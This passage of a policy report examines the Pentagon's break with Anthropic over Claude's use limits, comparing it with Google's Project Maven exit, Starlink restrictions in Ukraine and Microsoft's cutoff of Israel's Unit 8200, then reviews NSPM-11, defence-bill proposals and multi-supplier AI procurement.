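Other technology companies had limited or withdrawn services to military customers before the dispute over Claude. Google let a Pentagon drone contract lapse in 2019. SpaceX limited the Ukrainian armed forces' use of its Starlink satellite network in 2022 and 2023, and Microsoft cut off an Israeli military intelligence unit from some of its cloud services in 2025. Anthropic, by contrast, wanted to keep supplying Claude with its two limits, and the Pentagon ended the relationship.

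### Google and Project Maven

In September 2017 Google signed an 18-month contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI. The work was for Project Maven, the programme behind today's Maven Smart System. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that the contract was part of a push into government work by Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business. Google said its software only flagged objects for people to review. Many employees objected that the military could use the same detections to choose targets.

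Staff protests grew after Gizmodo and The Intercept revealed the contract in March 2018. The Intercept (2018) reported that several thousand employees signed a petition and nearly a dozen resigned. On 1 June, Greene told her staff that the contract would end on schedule in March 2019 and that there would be "no follow-on to Maven" (BuzzFeed News' *Google Backs Away From Controversial Military Drone Project*). She reportedly said that Google had signed the contract when it was keener on military work, and that the backlash had led to the decision not to renew it.

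The Pentagon therefore had nine months to find other contractors, and Google put no new limits on the tools in the meantime. Palantir took the lead, with Amazon and Microsoft doing parts of the work as subcontractors. Google had built its contribution on TensorFlow, its open-source machine-learning software, so the next contractors could use the same software without Google's permission. It is unclear how much the handover delayed the project.

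A week after Greene's announcement, Google published a set of AI principles that ruled out building weapons but not other military work. That October it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. This withdrawal, which was Google's own choice, probably cost the company more than anything else in the episode. In 2019 General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, criticised Google for work in China that he said helped the Chinese military, but the Pentagon never excluded the company. In 2022 it picked Google as one of four suppliers for its next big cloud programme.

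Google dropped the weapons pledge in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on national security. Five months later, Google won one of the Pentagon's $200 million AI awards. Employees seem to have much less influence than in 2018. After Google signed a new Pentagon AI contract in 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) described their leverage as limited.

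Google's pledge was a company policy, so Google could delete it without approval from a customer or a court. The Pentagon regained Google as a supplier without coercing it, but this took years, and the growing market for military AI may have influenced Google more than the Pentagon's patience did.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink provides internet access through thousands of satellites in low orbit and small dishes on the ground. SpaceX switched it on in Ukraine within days of the Russian invasion in February 2022, and it soon became essential to Ukrainian troops. By that October SpaceX had reportedly spent $80 million on the effort, according to Computing's *Musk 'switched off Starlink in Ukraine over nuclear fears'*. SpaceX runs the network, so it can decide where a dish will work by setting a boundary called a geofence.

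On the night of 16 September 2022, Ukraine sent explosive drone boats towards Russian warships in Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. The boats relied on Starlink for control and lost the connection before they arrived.

A year later, Walter Isaacson wrote in a biography of Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, that Musk had secretly ordered engineers to turn off coverage near the Crimean coast. Musk replied that the regions "were not activated" and that SpaceX "did not deactivate anything" (TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout*). Isaacson then corrected the story twice. On 8 September 2023 he wrote that the Ukrainians had wrongly believed the coverage reached Crimea, and that Musk had refused their request to extend it (Snopes, 2023). The next day he added that he had mistakenly thought Musk first adopted the policy on the night of the attack (Fortune,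 2023).

According to the corrected account, Musk refused to lift an existing limit. He said that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". He later added that American sanctions on Crimea prevented him from agreeing, and that he would have turned the service on if the president had ordered it.

Whether coverage in the area was ever active remains in dispute. Musk said it had never been, but the Washington Post, which had published an extract from the book, said in a correction quoted by the Daily Wire that he "had already disabled" coverage within 100 km of the coast. If the correction is right, SpaceX did switch off coverage, but earlier.

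Ukrainians who took part also say the link stopped abruptly 70 km from the target, according to Euromaidan Press' *UP*. Their account doesn't prove that anyone gave an order that night, because a boat would also lose its link abruptly if it crossed a geofence that was already in place. But a geofence extending 100 km from the coast should have cut the link well before the boat was 70 km from Sevastopol. One of the figures may be rough.

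Either way, the Ukrainians learned of the limit in the middle of an operation and had no time to adapt. They modified the boats and attacked Sevastopol again at the end of October.

A more serious case may have occurred two weeks after the first attack. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of the Kherson region while Ukrainian troops were retaking territory there. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If the report is true, soldiers lost a service they were already using, which is worse than failing to get an extension.

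In February 2023 Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, said the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from controlling drones through Starlink. She accepted Starlink's use for military communications but said SpaceX had never meant it for offensive purposes. She announced the restriction after it was in place, offered no transition period and did not explain exactly what SpaceX had blocked. Ukrainian forces kept relying on the network because they had nothing comparable.

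In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it was buying Starlink services for Ukraine. Isaacson said Musk had given the US military full control over some of the equipment, so that he would no longer decide where it worked. The contract's detailed terms are not public, so the extent of that control is unclear.

Of the three cases, Starlink best supports Hegseth's complaint about a supplier's "veto power". One executive, Musk, decided whether an attack could go ahead, using his own view of the risk of escalation. Isaacson thought Musk was "probably" right that the attack would have caused a major war. But a military can hardly plan around an executive's judgement, even when it is good. The Pentagon kept Starlink as a supplier and dealt with the problem by paying for more control.

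### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200, Israel's main signals-intelligence unit, began storing intercepted phone calls between Palestinians on Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, in 2022, according to a joint investigation that the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call published on 6 August 2025. The unit reportedly lacked the capacity to store an entire population's calls itself. Berger (2025), in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*, recounts that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025.

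Microsoft (2025) had announced in May that it found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms. The Institute for Human Rights and Business argues that this first review cleared the company partly because "those who knew most told the least" (*Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*). After the August article, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review.

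On 25 September Microsoft's president announced that the company had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry. Smith (2025) gave the reason in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*: "We do not provide technology to facilitate mass surveillance of civilians." The ministry kept its other services, including cybersecurity. Microsoft's rule is broader than Anthropic's limit on surveillance, which protects only Americans and so would not have ruled out Unit 8200's programme.

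Microsoft says it never looked at the stored calls, because it promises customers privacy. Covington worked from Microsoft's business records, such as those showing how much storage the ministry was using. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information the company could not get. Anthropic would also have depended on leaks.

Microsoft's conclusion was less clear than the headlines suggested. Smith wrote only that the evidence "supports elements of" the Guardian's reporting. According to Fabian's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data*, the Guardian reported that Microsoft had told Israeli officials a week before the announcement that the unit had violated the company's terms. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* left the findings unchanged and added that the ministry had been able to submit evidence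 that its use was allowed. The Decoder criticised the company for closing the matter without anyone examining the data.

Microsoft apparently gave the unit about a week's formal notice, but the article had given it seven weeks' warning. The unit reportedly moved as much as 8,000 terabytes out of the Dutch data centre soon after the article was published, perhaps to Amazon's cloud (Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*). Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered questions about this. Military officials said the unit had backed up everything in advance, and a senior defence source told The Jerusalem Post that operations had not suffered.

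*Microsoft's Kill Switch Over Israel's National Security*, an opinion article from the Israel Democracy Institute, claims that the cut-off had already affected signals intelligence. Officials had a reason to play down the damage, and the article was written to warn of the country's dependence. The reports of an early transfer support the officials' account, at least for the recordings.

Israel gave Microsoft less work but did not formally penalise it. By May 2026 defence units had moved a significant part of their cloud systems to Amazon and Google, according to estimates in Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. The defence ministry still wanted to renew its Microsoft contract at the end of the year, on a smaller scale. The head of Microsoft's Israeli office lost his job as a result of the company's own inquiry into whether the office had been open about the ministry's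 use of Microsoft's services.

Berger warns that if companies often cut off security agencies, governments may stop relying on private suppliers, especially foreign ones. So far Israel has moved to other American companies whose contracts give it more protection. Amazon and Google provide cloud services to the Israeli government under a 2021 agreement called Project Nimbus. According to the digital-rights group EFF, they reportedly cannot deny those services to particular agencies, including the military. This restriction goes further than Hegseth's any-lawful-use clause, which doesn't by itself oblige a supplier to keep providing its model.

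Berger also makes the best case for letting suppliers refuse. Courts tend to defer to governments on national security, and an intelligence service that has just failed to prevent an attack has a strong incentive to collect more information. A company may then be the only outsider able to stop an abusive programme. He admits it is far from obvious that companies are good judges of which programmes are abusive.

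### Comparison with the 2026 dispute

| | Google, 2018 | SpaceX, 2022–23 | Microsoft, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who ended or limited the service | Google | SpaceX | Microsoft | The Pentagon, after Anthropic refused its terms |
| Notice | Nine months | None reported | About a week, reportedly | Six months, later extended by a month |
| Substitute | Other contractors | Nothing comparable | Other cloud companies | None ready on classified networks at first |
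| Government's response | No exclusion | The Pentagon bought the service | Work moved to rivals | Formal designations and a government-wide ban |

Only Anthropic faced formal retaliation, although it had not withdrawn anything and had offered to help switch to another supplier. The Pentagon had to replace Claude by a deadline it had set itself, so its difficulties in doing so are weak evidence of how it would cope if a supplier withdrew.

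Ukraine could not realistically punish SpaceX, and Israel had limited power over a foreign company whose products it still needed. Google's case is closer to Anthropic's, because Google was also an American company dealing with the Pentagon while Trump was president. But Google left quietly and asked for nothing, whereas Anthropic wanted to stay on its own conditions.

That difference can't be the whole explanation, because SpaceX also kept supplying on its own conditions, and the Pentagon became its customer in Ukraine. In May 2026 the Pentagon included Google and SpaceX among the suppliers it chose for its classified networks, so it evidently does not hold past limits against a company that accepts its terms now. The cases suggest that the severity of the response in 2026 had more to do with the officials in charge and the public quarrel than with any settled practice towards suppliers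 that set limits.

The comparison is weaker on substitutes, because the three services are replaced in very different ways. A phone recording is identical on Amazon's servers and on Microsoft's, and copying 8,000 terabytes over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection would take about a week. But Microsoft also disabled AI services, and Israeli officials have not said how the unit replaced those. Their assurance that no information was lost does not show that the unit could still analyse it as well as before.

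A satellite network cannot be copied, so a competitor to Starlink has to launch its own satellites, and a Starlink dish won't connect to them. Until a rival network exists, a military customer can only negotiate for control or find another way to guide its drones.

A language model is easier to replace than a satellite network but harder to replace than stored data, because staff have to test the new model and rewrite their instructions. But the Pentagon could keep running its own copy of Claude for seven months after relations broke down, whereas Ukraine had no copy of Starlink to use when its boats lost the signal.

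## How have contract rules changed since the dispute?

In NSPM-11, the memorandum of 5 June 2026, President Trump turned the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic into policy for every national security agency. He told agencies not to depend on AI that a supplier could switch off or alter, and to drop companies that repeatedly acted against that policy. A presidential memorandum binds only officials, so it affects a supplier only when an agency writes it into a contract or ends one.

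### What NSPM-11 requires

Trump blamed earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". Under section 2(c) of the White House memorandum, agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or block the use of an AI system that American forces rely on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* treats this as a duty to use contract clauses, but the memorandum also allows "other means", such as running a model on government machines.

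Section 2(c) covers what a supplier can do, regardless of what it intends. This standard is hard to satisfy because a contract can forbid a cloud host to turn off its computers but can't remove its ability to do so. Agencies will probably accept a binding promise instead, because few have the chips and engineers to run every model themselves. OpenAI may have more to change than Anthropic did, because it runs and updates its own safety software on the models it supplies to the Pentagon. Officials would have to approve each material update, and someone would have to decide which updates are material.

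NSPM-11 does not contain the phrase "any lawful use", Hegseth's demand in January. Section 2(c) clearly applies to a remote off switch or a secret update, but it is much less clear that a written ban on certain uses gives a supplier the "capability to prevent use". Anthropic could argue that its ban never stopped Claude from answering anyone. The government could reply that a supplier can still prevent a forbidden use, though slowly, by ending the contract. Breaking Defense took the broader view, describing the memorandum as aimed at any company that tries to restrict how the government uses its AI.

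Section 3(b) requires an end to contracts and subcontracts with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" at odds with the policy, unless an agency head grants a waiver. Trump did not define a pattern. Refusing one clause in one negotiation is arguably not a pattern, but refusing the same clause at four agencies might be.

Section 4(a) gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to update their buying procedures so they can quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. Trump wanted to close the gap between the models the public can use and those available to national security staff.

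These rules do not stop other parts of the government from cutting off an agency's access to a model. A week after Trump signed the memorandum, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Mythos 5, and parts of the National Security Agency lost access to it. Section 2(c) did not prevent the restriction because it concerns companies and adversaries.

### What it replaced and what it kept

NSPM-11 revoked President Biden's memorandum on the same subject, NSM-25, and the guidance issued under it. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz), Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, describes one practical change. Under Biden, suppliers could volunteer their frontier models for testing by a civilian standards body. Trump moved testing into the national security agencies and wanted to make reliability a condition of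 the contract.

Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden-era policies, and Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded Project Maven, both see more continuity than change. They point to what Trump kept, including testing and human responsibility. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for how their staff use AI.

Section 2(d) forbids agencies to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" and directs them to respect the Constitution and privacy law. The civil-liberties group EPIC dismissed such language as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). That is harsh, since a written order gives an agency's lawyers something to cite when they object to a project. But section 2(d) doesn't cover the practice that worried Amodei most, bulk analysis of records an agency has bought legally.

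Under section 7(c), the memorandum creates no rights against the government, so nobody can enforce it in court. An American challenging an agency's analysis of their records would have to rely on the Constitution or a statute. A supplier that lost its contract under section 3(b) would need another legal ground, such as the free-speech claim that succeeded before Judge Lin.

### From policy to clauses

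Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer at George Washington University, told Breaking Defense that the administration will have to carry out the policy company by company and contract by contract. She said it clearly wants to be able to remove contractors and subcontractors more easily, but "I'm waiting to see what that looks like in a clause." Nand Mulchandani, a former CIA chief technology officer, agreed, calling the quarrel with Anthropic "a contract issue that got out of hand." He said NSPM-11 mainly guides the officials who negotiate such contracts.

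The clause would matter, for example, if an intelligence agency had signed a two-year contract in March 2026 that included the supplier's ban on bulk analysis of Americans' data. NSPM-11 would not have removed that ban in June. The agency could ask for an amendment, but the supplier could refuse. The agency could then end the contract for its own convenience, which usually means paying for the work already done.

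Trump also mentioned termination for default, which is harsher because the supplier may have to cover the extra cost of a replacement. An agency can use it only against a supplier that has broken its obligations, and a company does not break them by insisting on a term both sides signed. But if the next contract forbids unapproved changes to the model, a supplier that quietly installed a new filter would be in breach, and the agency could terminate for default.

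Shanahan thought that if the administration lost its court cases against Anthropic, the memorandum could give it a "do-over" by letting it cancel the company's contracts again under the new policy. Tillipman considered that unlikely and thought Trump was preparing for the next dispute, whichever supplier it involved. The Pentagon has had little need to cancel the contracts again since the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation in September.

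It is unclear whether any agency has yet turned section 2(c) into a standard clause. OpenAI's published terms predate NSPM-11. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for civilian agencies, also began drafting AI terms before the memorandum, in March. A company that sells the same model to a civilian department and to the Pentagon may therefore have to satisfy two sets of rules.

Congress had already ordered some contract rules in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA* that section 1513 requires the Pentagon to develop security standards for AI systems and apply them to contractors, normally by amending its procurement regulations. The standards must cover insider threats, data poisoning and tampering, so they would address the government's fear that a supplier might hide harmful behaviour in a new version of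 a model. They would apply to every supplier, not just one in a dispute with the defence secretary.

The deadlines are poorly coordinated. The Pentagon had until early October 2026 to speed up its adoption of new models, but the standard framework for assessing models, which the same act requires, isn't due until June 2027. The Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major systems, which Congress limited to those with at least 500 users a year. As Basumallik and colleagues point out, a powerful model used by a small team could fall outside the definition, even if the team does very sensitive work.

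### The autumn deadlines

Trump set most of the follow-up work for 90 or 120 days after 5 June.

| Due | Task | Who had to do it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Update Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | Hegseth |
| 3 September | Set rules for governing AI in national security systems | The committee that oversees those systems and the White House budget office |
| 3 September | Issue a classified annex | Not stated |
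| 3 September | Plan for more computing power and an AI test range | The president's science adviser and the budget office |
| 3 October | Update procurement to bring in models from several suppliers | Hegseth and the heads of the intelligence agencies |
| 3 October | Submit standard methods for testing AI | Hegseth, through the NSA's director, and the director of national intelligence |

The public might not see the results, because the annex is secret and White House officials review the testing methods before any publication.

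The directive is the most important item for suppliers because a contract limit that refers to Pentagon policy, such as OpenAI's limit on autonomous weapons, may change when the policy changes. Trump ordered yearly reviews, each of which could reopen the question of what the policy allows.

Shanahan told Breaking Defense that 90 days was enough for modest changes but not for a proper overhaul. The 2023 version came out shortly after the release of ChatGPT, so it needed some updating. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, also favoured an update over a rewrite. Horowitz suggested making the text easier for the public to understand, because many people outside the Pentagon now read a document written for its own staff.

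As of early December 2026, three months after the deadline, no revised directive appears to be public. Hegseth may have missed the deadline or issued a version that the Pentagon has not released. Congress might know which, because the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief the armed services and defence spending committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain its reasons.

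Hegseth announced plans for an "Autonomous Warfare Command" on 30 September, without waiting for new public rules to govern such work. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, a headquarters that directs forces from several services (Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*).

### What Congress proposed

The defence authorisation bill is one of the few that Congress passes every year, so members attach AI rules to it. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version for fiscal 2027 on 10 June, and the House passed its own on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that negotiators had agreed. It still needed a vote in both chambers and the president's signature.

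The committee versions show what members wanted after the dispute, but the negotiators could change or drop any part of them. The research section of the negotiated bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes autonomy requirements for unmanned ships and a trial of automated data security for AI systems, neither of which concerns the limits a supplier may set.

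#### The Senate committee's weapons rules

Democratic Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed made the most detailed proposal, which the committee's Republican majority accepted into the draft. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the proposal would put the review process of Directive 3000.09 into law and explain what "appropriate levels of human judgment" means in practice. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or shut it down, and take manual control if it failed. The weapon would also have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, which would help investigators after a mistaken strike.

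The committee also adopted much of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, who wanted people to keep authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

In February, Coons had defended Anthropic's weapons limit, describing it as a ban on operations without a human-enabled off switch. His proposal would have legally required something close to that for every supplier's model. That requirement is looser than a ban on fully autonomous weapons, because a weapon could choose and attack targets by itself as long as somebody could stop it. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The only outright ban covers any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed banning AI from nuclear targeting too, but the committee left that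 out.

If Congress enacted these rules, they would also change what an any-lawful-use clause permits. The clause would not cover a weapon without a working off switch, and suppliers would not have to negotiate that exclusion. Hegseth could not waive the off-switch requirement unless Congress let him.

Testing may be the weak point. The committee would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that these systems work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt, but the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

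#### The House and targeting software

The House committee gave the Pentagon more freedom over autonomous weapons but looked more closely at software like Maven. Section 1513 of its draft has the same number as the 2026 security provision but covers the Pentagon's policy on autonomous and AI-enabled systems (House Armed Services Committee). It would require the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for AI that would "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. These decisions include planning operations, developing targets and choosing weapons.

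Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called this a "big change". He said conventional planning involves many specialists who check each other, whereas it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached a recommendation. Unlike Anthropic's limits, the proposal also covers the preparation of strikes in which a person makes the final choice.

William Bender, a retired general and former Air Force chief information officer, supported congressional oversight but worried that lawmakers would be slow to relax the rules as the technology improved. That concern is reasonable for a statute with detailed technical requirements. The House text leaves the details to the Pentagon, so the concern applies less to it, but the text would also constrain the Pentagon much less.

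#### Surveillance and supply-chain risk

Congress did less about surveillance. Liang reports that the Senate committee's protections were less specific than those in other Democratic senators' bills. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still asking negotiators for "robust guardrails" in the final bill.

Field (2026) lists supply-chain sourcing prohibitions and risk frameworks among the fairly modest procurement reforms in the two chambers' bills. A narrower definition in FASCSA would help Anthropic most, because the D.C. Circuit relied on the words "any person" and "manipulate" to uphold the company's designation. Congress can also exclude suppliers by name. In the 2026 act, it banned certain foreign AI products, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, so that exclusion did not depend on one official's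 judgement of a company's conduct.

### Continuity, careful suppliers and executive discretion

The new rules are easiest to justify where they forbid surprise changes. In 2022 Ukrainian forces learned during an attack that their Starlink connection would not reach the target. A military needs to know about such limits beforehand, whatever it thinks of the supplier's reasons. A careful company could accept a ban on surprise changes without giving up its principles. Anthropic swore that it could neither switch off nor alter the copies of Claude on classified networks, so it already seems to meet most of section 2(c).

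That also means section 2(c) would not have prevented the dispute, which was about permitted uses. Section 3(b) can cause the interruption that section 2(c) is meant to prevent, because staff lose a working model when their agency ends a contract over a supplier's conduct. The removal of Claude showed that replacing a model can take months.

Horowitz asks how the United States benefits from losing the talent and technology of one of the world's leading AI companies. Other suppliers stayed, however, and by May eight companies had signed agreements for the classified networks after seeing what happened to Anthropic. There is little sign so far of a general retreat from military work, although those companies signed before Trump issued NSPM-11.

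The rules may also discourage suppliers from reporting problems, an effect that is harder to detect. Suppose a supplier's engineers discover that their model sometimes outputs made-up map coordinates when given damaged documents. They would want to block that use until they had fixed the problem, and section 2(c) requires them to ask first. Officials would presumably agree. But a company that often asks for such restrictions may wonder whether its requests will one day count as a "pattern of conduct". Agencies could avoid discouraging reports by adding a clause stating that good-faith safety warnings never count against a supplier.

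The objection about executive discretion is more serious, because it applies even if every supplier stays. Nguyen argues that NSPM-11 settles who controls a model in use but not who decides what counts as lawful (Nguyen and Horowitz). For now, the executive branch mostly decides. Its lawyers interpret the statutes, Hegseth can rewrite the weapons directive, and his deputy can waive the reviews it requires for urgent military need. Horowitz doubts that readers will trust this administration to apply its own language on accountability, since it has acted as if executive power had no limits.

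The Pentagon must report some of these decisions to Congress, but the reporting requirements do not let Congress stop a weapon. Under the 2026 act, the Pentagon must tell the defence committees within 30 days of waiving the weapons directive, and must give the reason and expected duration in an unclassified notice. It must also report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

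No similar duty is known to cover the bulk analysis of purchased data. Congress could forbid it with a single sentence in a statute, which would bind every agency and cover every supplier's model. Any-lawful-use clauses would then exclude it automatically. Both Nguyen and Horowitz look to Congress for this kind of check. Until Congress acts, a supplier that wants to rule out such work has to negotiate its own limit, and NSPM-11 makes that riskier.

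## Does buying from several suppliers reduce the dependence?

On 10 September 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, told reporters that the Pentagon had made a mistake by being "solely reliant on one model". He said it would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because the supplier might have fallen behind its competitors and left soldiers with a worse tool. His remedy, according to Vincent, was "to get multiple models". By then the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies for its classified networks. These agreements protect the military fairly well against losing any one model company, but they do much less to reduce its dependence on Palantir, whose software carries the language models in Maven.

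### How to measure dependence

A commander can learn little from the number of suppliers alone. It also matters how long a switch would take, how much worse the work would be afterwards, and whether some other company in the supply chain has no substitute.

Suppose a command uses a model to translate 1,000 documents a day. Three other suppliers have signed contracts, but only one has a model cleared for the command's network, so the command has only one spare model. Switching to it would take six weeks of rewriting prompts and checking results, and it gets 4% of personal names wrong, compared with 1% for the current model. Both models run through the same integrator's software, so the command would have no replacement if it lost access to that software.

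The Pentagon's own position looks like this on the same measures:

| Measure | February 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models in use on classified networks | Reportedly one | At least two, ChatGPT and Grok |
| Time to replace the main model | Estimates from three to 18 months | About seven months, from experience |
| Performance lost in the switch | Unknown | None, according to Michael |
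| Companies in Maven without a ready substitute | Anthropic and Palantir | Palantir |

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) offer a way to look for the last problem. They draw the AI industry as a network, with arrows from each supplier to the organisations it supplies. A chokepoint is a place where a few organisations control what reaches everyone further along. Their software found links among about 9,700 organisations in more than 13,000 public documents. They acknowledge that these documents omit private deals, so the map is probably least complete for classified work.

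The idea is still useful without the data, because anyone can delete one company from such a drawing and check whether the users are still connected to a model. In February, deleting either Anthropic or Palantir would have cut off Maven's users. By autumn, deleting Palantir would still have cut them off, but deleting Anthropic would not.

### The eight agreements for classified networks

On 1 May, the War Department announced the agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. They cover Secret networks and the most highly classified systems and are for "lawful operational use", which is close to the wording Anthropic had refused. Oracle joined a few hours after the other seven, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

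Not all eight companies supply their own frontier models. Michael divided them into open-source developers, companies with proprietary models, and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. Oracle is mainly a cloud host in this context, and Nvidia is best known for chips. The suppliers most directly comparable to Anthropic are OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI.

The eight companies are also not all independent of each other. Nvidia backs the start-up Reflection. Microsoft has reportedly invested about $13 billion in OpenAI (Grogan, 2026, *The End of the Foundation Model Era*). A financial or technical problem at one company could therefore affect another that the Pentagon counts as a separate source.

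A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies in the announcement already had contracts while others were still settling the details. The Pentagon did not say when the models would be available or what it was paying. Analysts on classified networks may have had no more models to choose from on 2 May than on 30 April.

For now, a second supplier is useful in an emergency only if the Pentagon approved its model long before, because approval takes much longer than selection. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September that new purchasing methods had cut the time for choosing a supplier from months to less than ten days. But the whole process, from a public call for proposals to permission to run on a network, could still take 18 months, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Stanley's office was testing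 whether AI could speed up approvals.

### ChatGPT and Grok join GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil, the platform for unclassified office work, offered only Google's Gemini for almost nine months. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok became available there on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Officials had promised in December that Claude would be added too, but the dispute ended that plan.

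The ChatGPT launch is a second measure of how long it takes to add a supplier. Work on the Pentagon's version began in February. In June an OpenAI official expected it to be ready in early July, but it went live almost two months after that, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). A willing supplier with a well-known product therefore needed more than six months to reach an unclassified platform that already existed, nearly as long as the Pentagon took to remove Claude from its classified systems.

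GenAI.mil had one million users after two months, according to the War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, and 1.3 million after five, according to the announcement of 1 May. Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, reported almost 1.7 million by 2 July. In late September, an official reported more than two million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

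The September figure would mean that about two thirds of the Pentagon's three million personnel use the platform every week. That implies a big jump, because the earlier figures seem to count everyone who had ever logged in. The arrival of two popular products could explain part of the increase.

These figures don't show how the work is divided among the three models. If nine in ten users still use Gemini, losing Google would disrupt the Pentagon almost as much as before. A breakdown by model would measure diversification better than the total does.

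Staff may also use different models for different tasks. One official told Nextgov that Gemini was better for searching and ChatGPT for "text-based work". This is a sensible way to get good results, but it means users know only one model for each job. Another model is a real backup only if they have practised the same task on it. Lopez describes another use, asking two or three models the same question to get more than one opinion, which gives staff that practice.

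New forms of dependence are already developing on the platform. Grok users can save "reusable playbooks", and ChatGPT users can build custom assistants for repeated jobs such as filling in travel forms. Each of these tools is tied to one product. If thousands of offices build them, removing either supplier in 2028 will mean rebuilding the ones made with its product, much as Palantir had to rebuild the prompts and workflows in Maven.

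### Are the replacements as good?

Most of the public evidence on quality comes from officials. Michael made the claim most favourable to the switch, that Maven's users preferred the replacements, but he gave no numbers.

The comparison may also have been uneven. The Pentagon was trying to get rid of Claude, so it had little reason to install new versions, and users may have compared the latest ChatGPT with a Claude model from months earlier. If so, their preference shows that newer models are better than older ones, and is weaker evidence of a difference between the two companies.

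Michael's account in March was more mixed. In remarks that CSIS quotes, he credited Claude with "a good use case on coding" and said OpenAI's Codex was "coming up strong", and he thought xAI had an advantage with real-time content and Google with robotics. These different strengths are a better argument for buying several models than his later claim that the new ones are simply preferable, because they give the military a reason to keep all of them, including Claude, even when no supplier is causing trouble.

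The official who said that 20 minutes with Claude at home equalled four hours on government systems blamed those systems' lack of agents and of connections to other software, rather than the models. GenAI.mil had no API access, for example, so the official's own programs could not send requests to a model automatically.

An official might, for example, have to answer 40 routine emails about a training course. At home, the official could use an agent to open each message, look up the date in a calendar, draft a reply and leave it for approval. On GenAI.mil, the official would have to copy each email into a chat window, paste in the relevant dates, and copy the answer back. Swapping Gemini for Claude would hardly change that, because most of the four hours would still go on copying.

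The official compared Claude connected to other software with government models that lacked those connections, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the connections. That would require timing the same tasks with Claude and with another model, each with and without the connections. The estimate is also one person's impression, and that person likes Claude enough to pay for it. In addition, work that an official can do on a home computer is probably easier than work that has to stay on government systems.

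The complaint about agents is puzzling because the War Department had said in May that GenAI.mil's users had deployed "hundreds of thousands of agents". Perhaps the official's account lacked the feature. More likely, the department was counting assistants with saved instructions, which are much less useful than the programs the official wanted, which can act in other software. Either way, adding two more models to the platform would have helped this official little. Better connections to other software would have helped more and made any of the three models more useful.

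### When a second supplier doesn't help

To illustrate how much diversification can help, suppose each model supplier has a 10% chance of becoming unavailable in a given year and the integrator has a 2% chance. With one model supplier, users lose service if either company becomes unavailable, so the annual chance of losing service is 1 − (0.90 × 0.98), or 11.8%.

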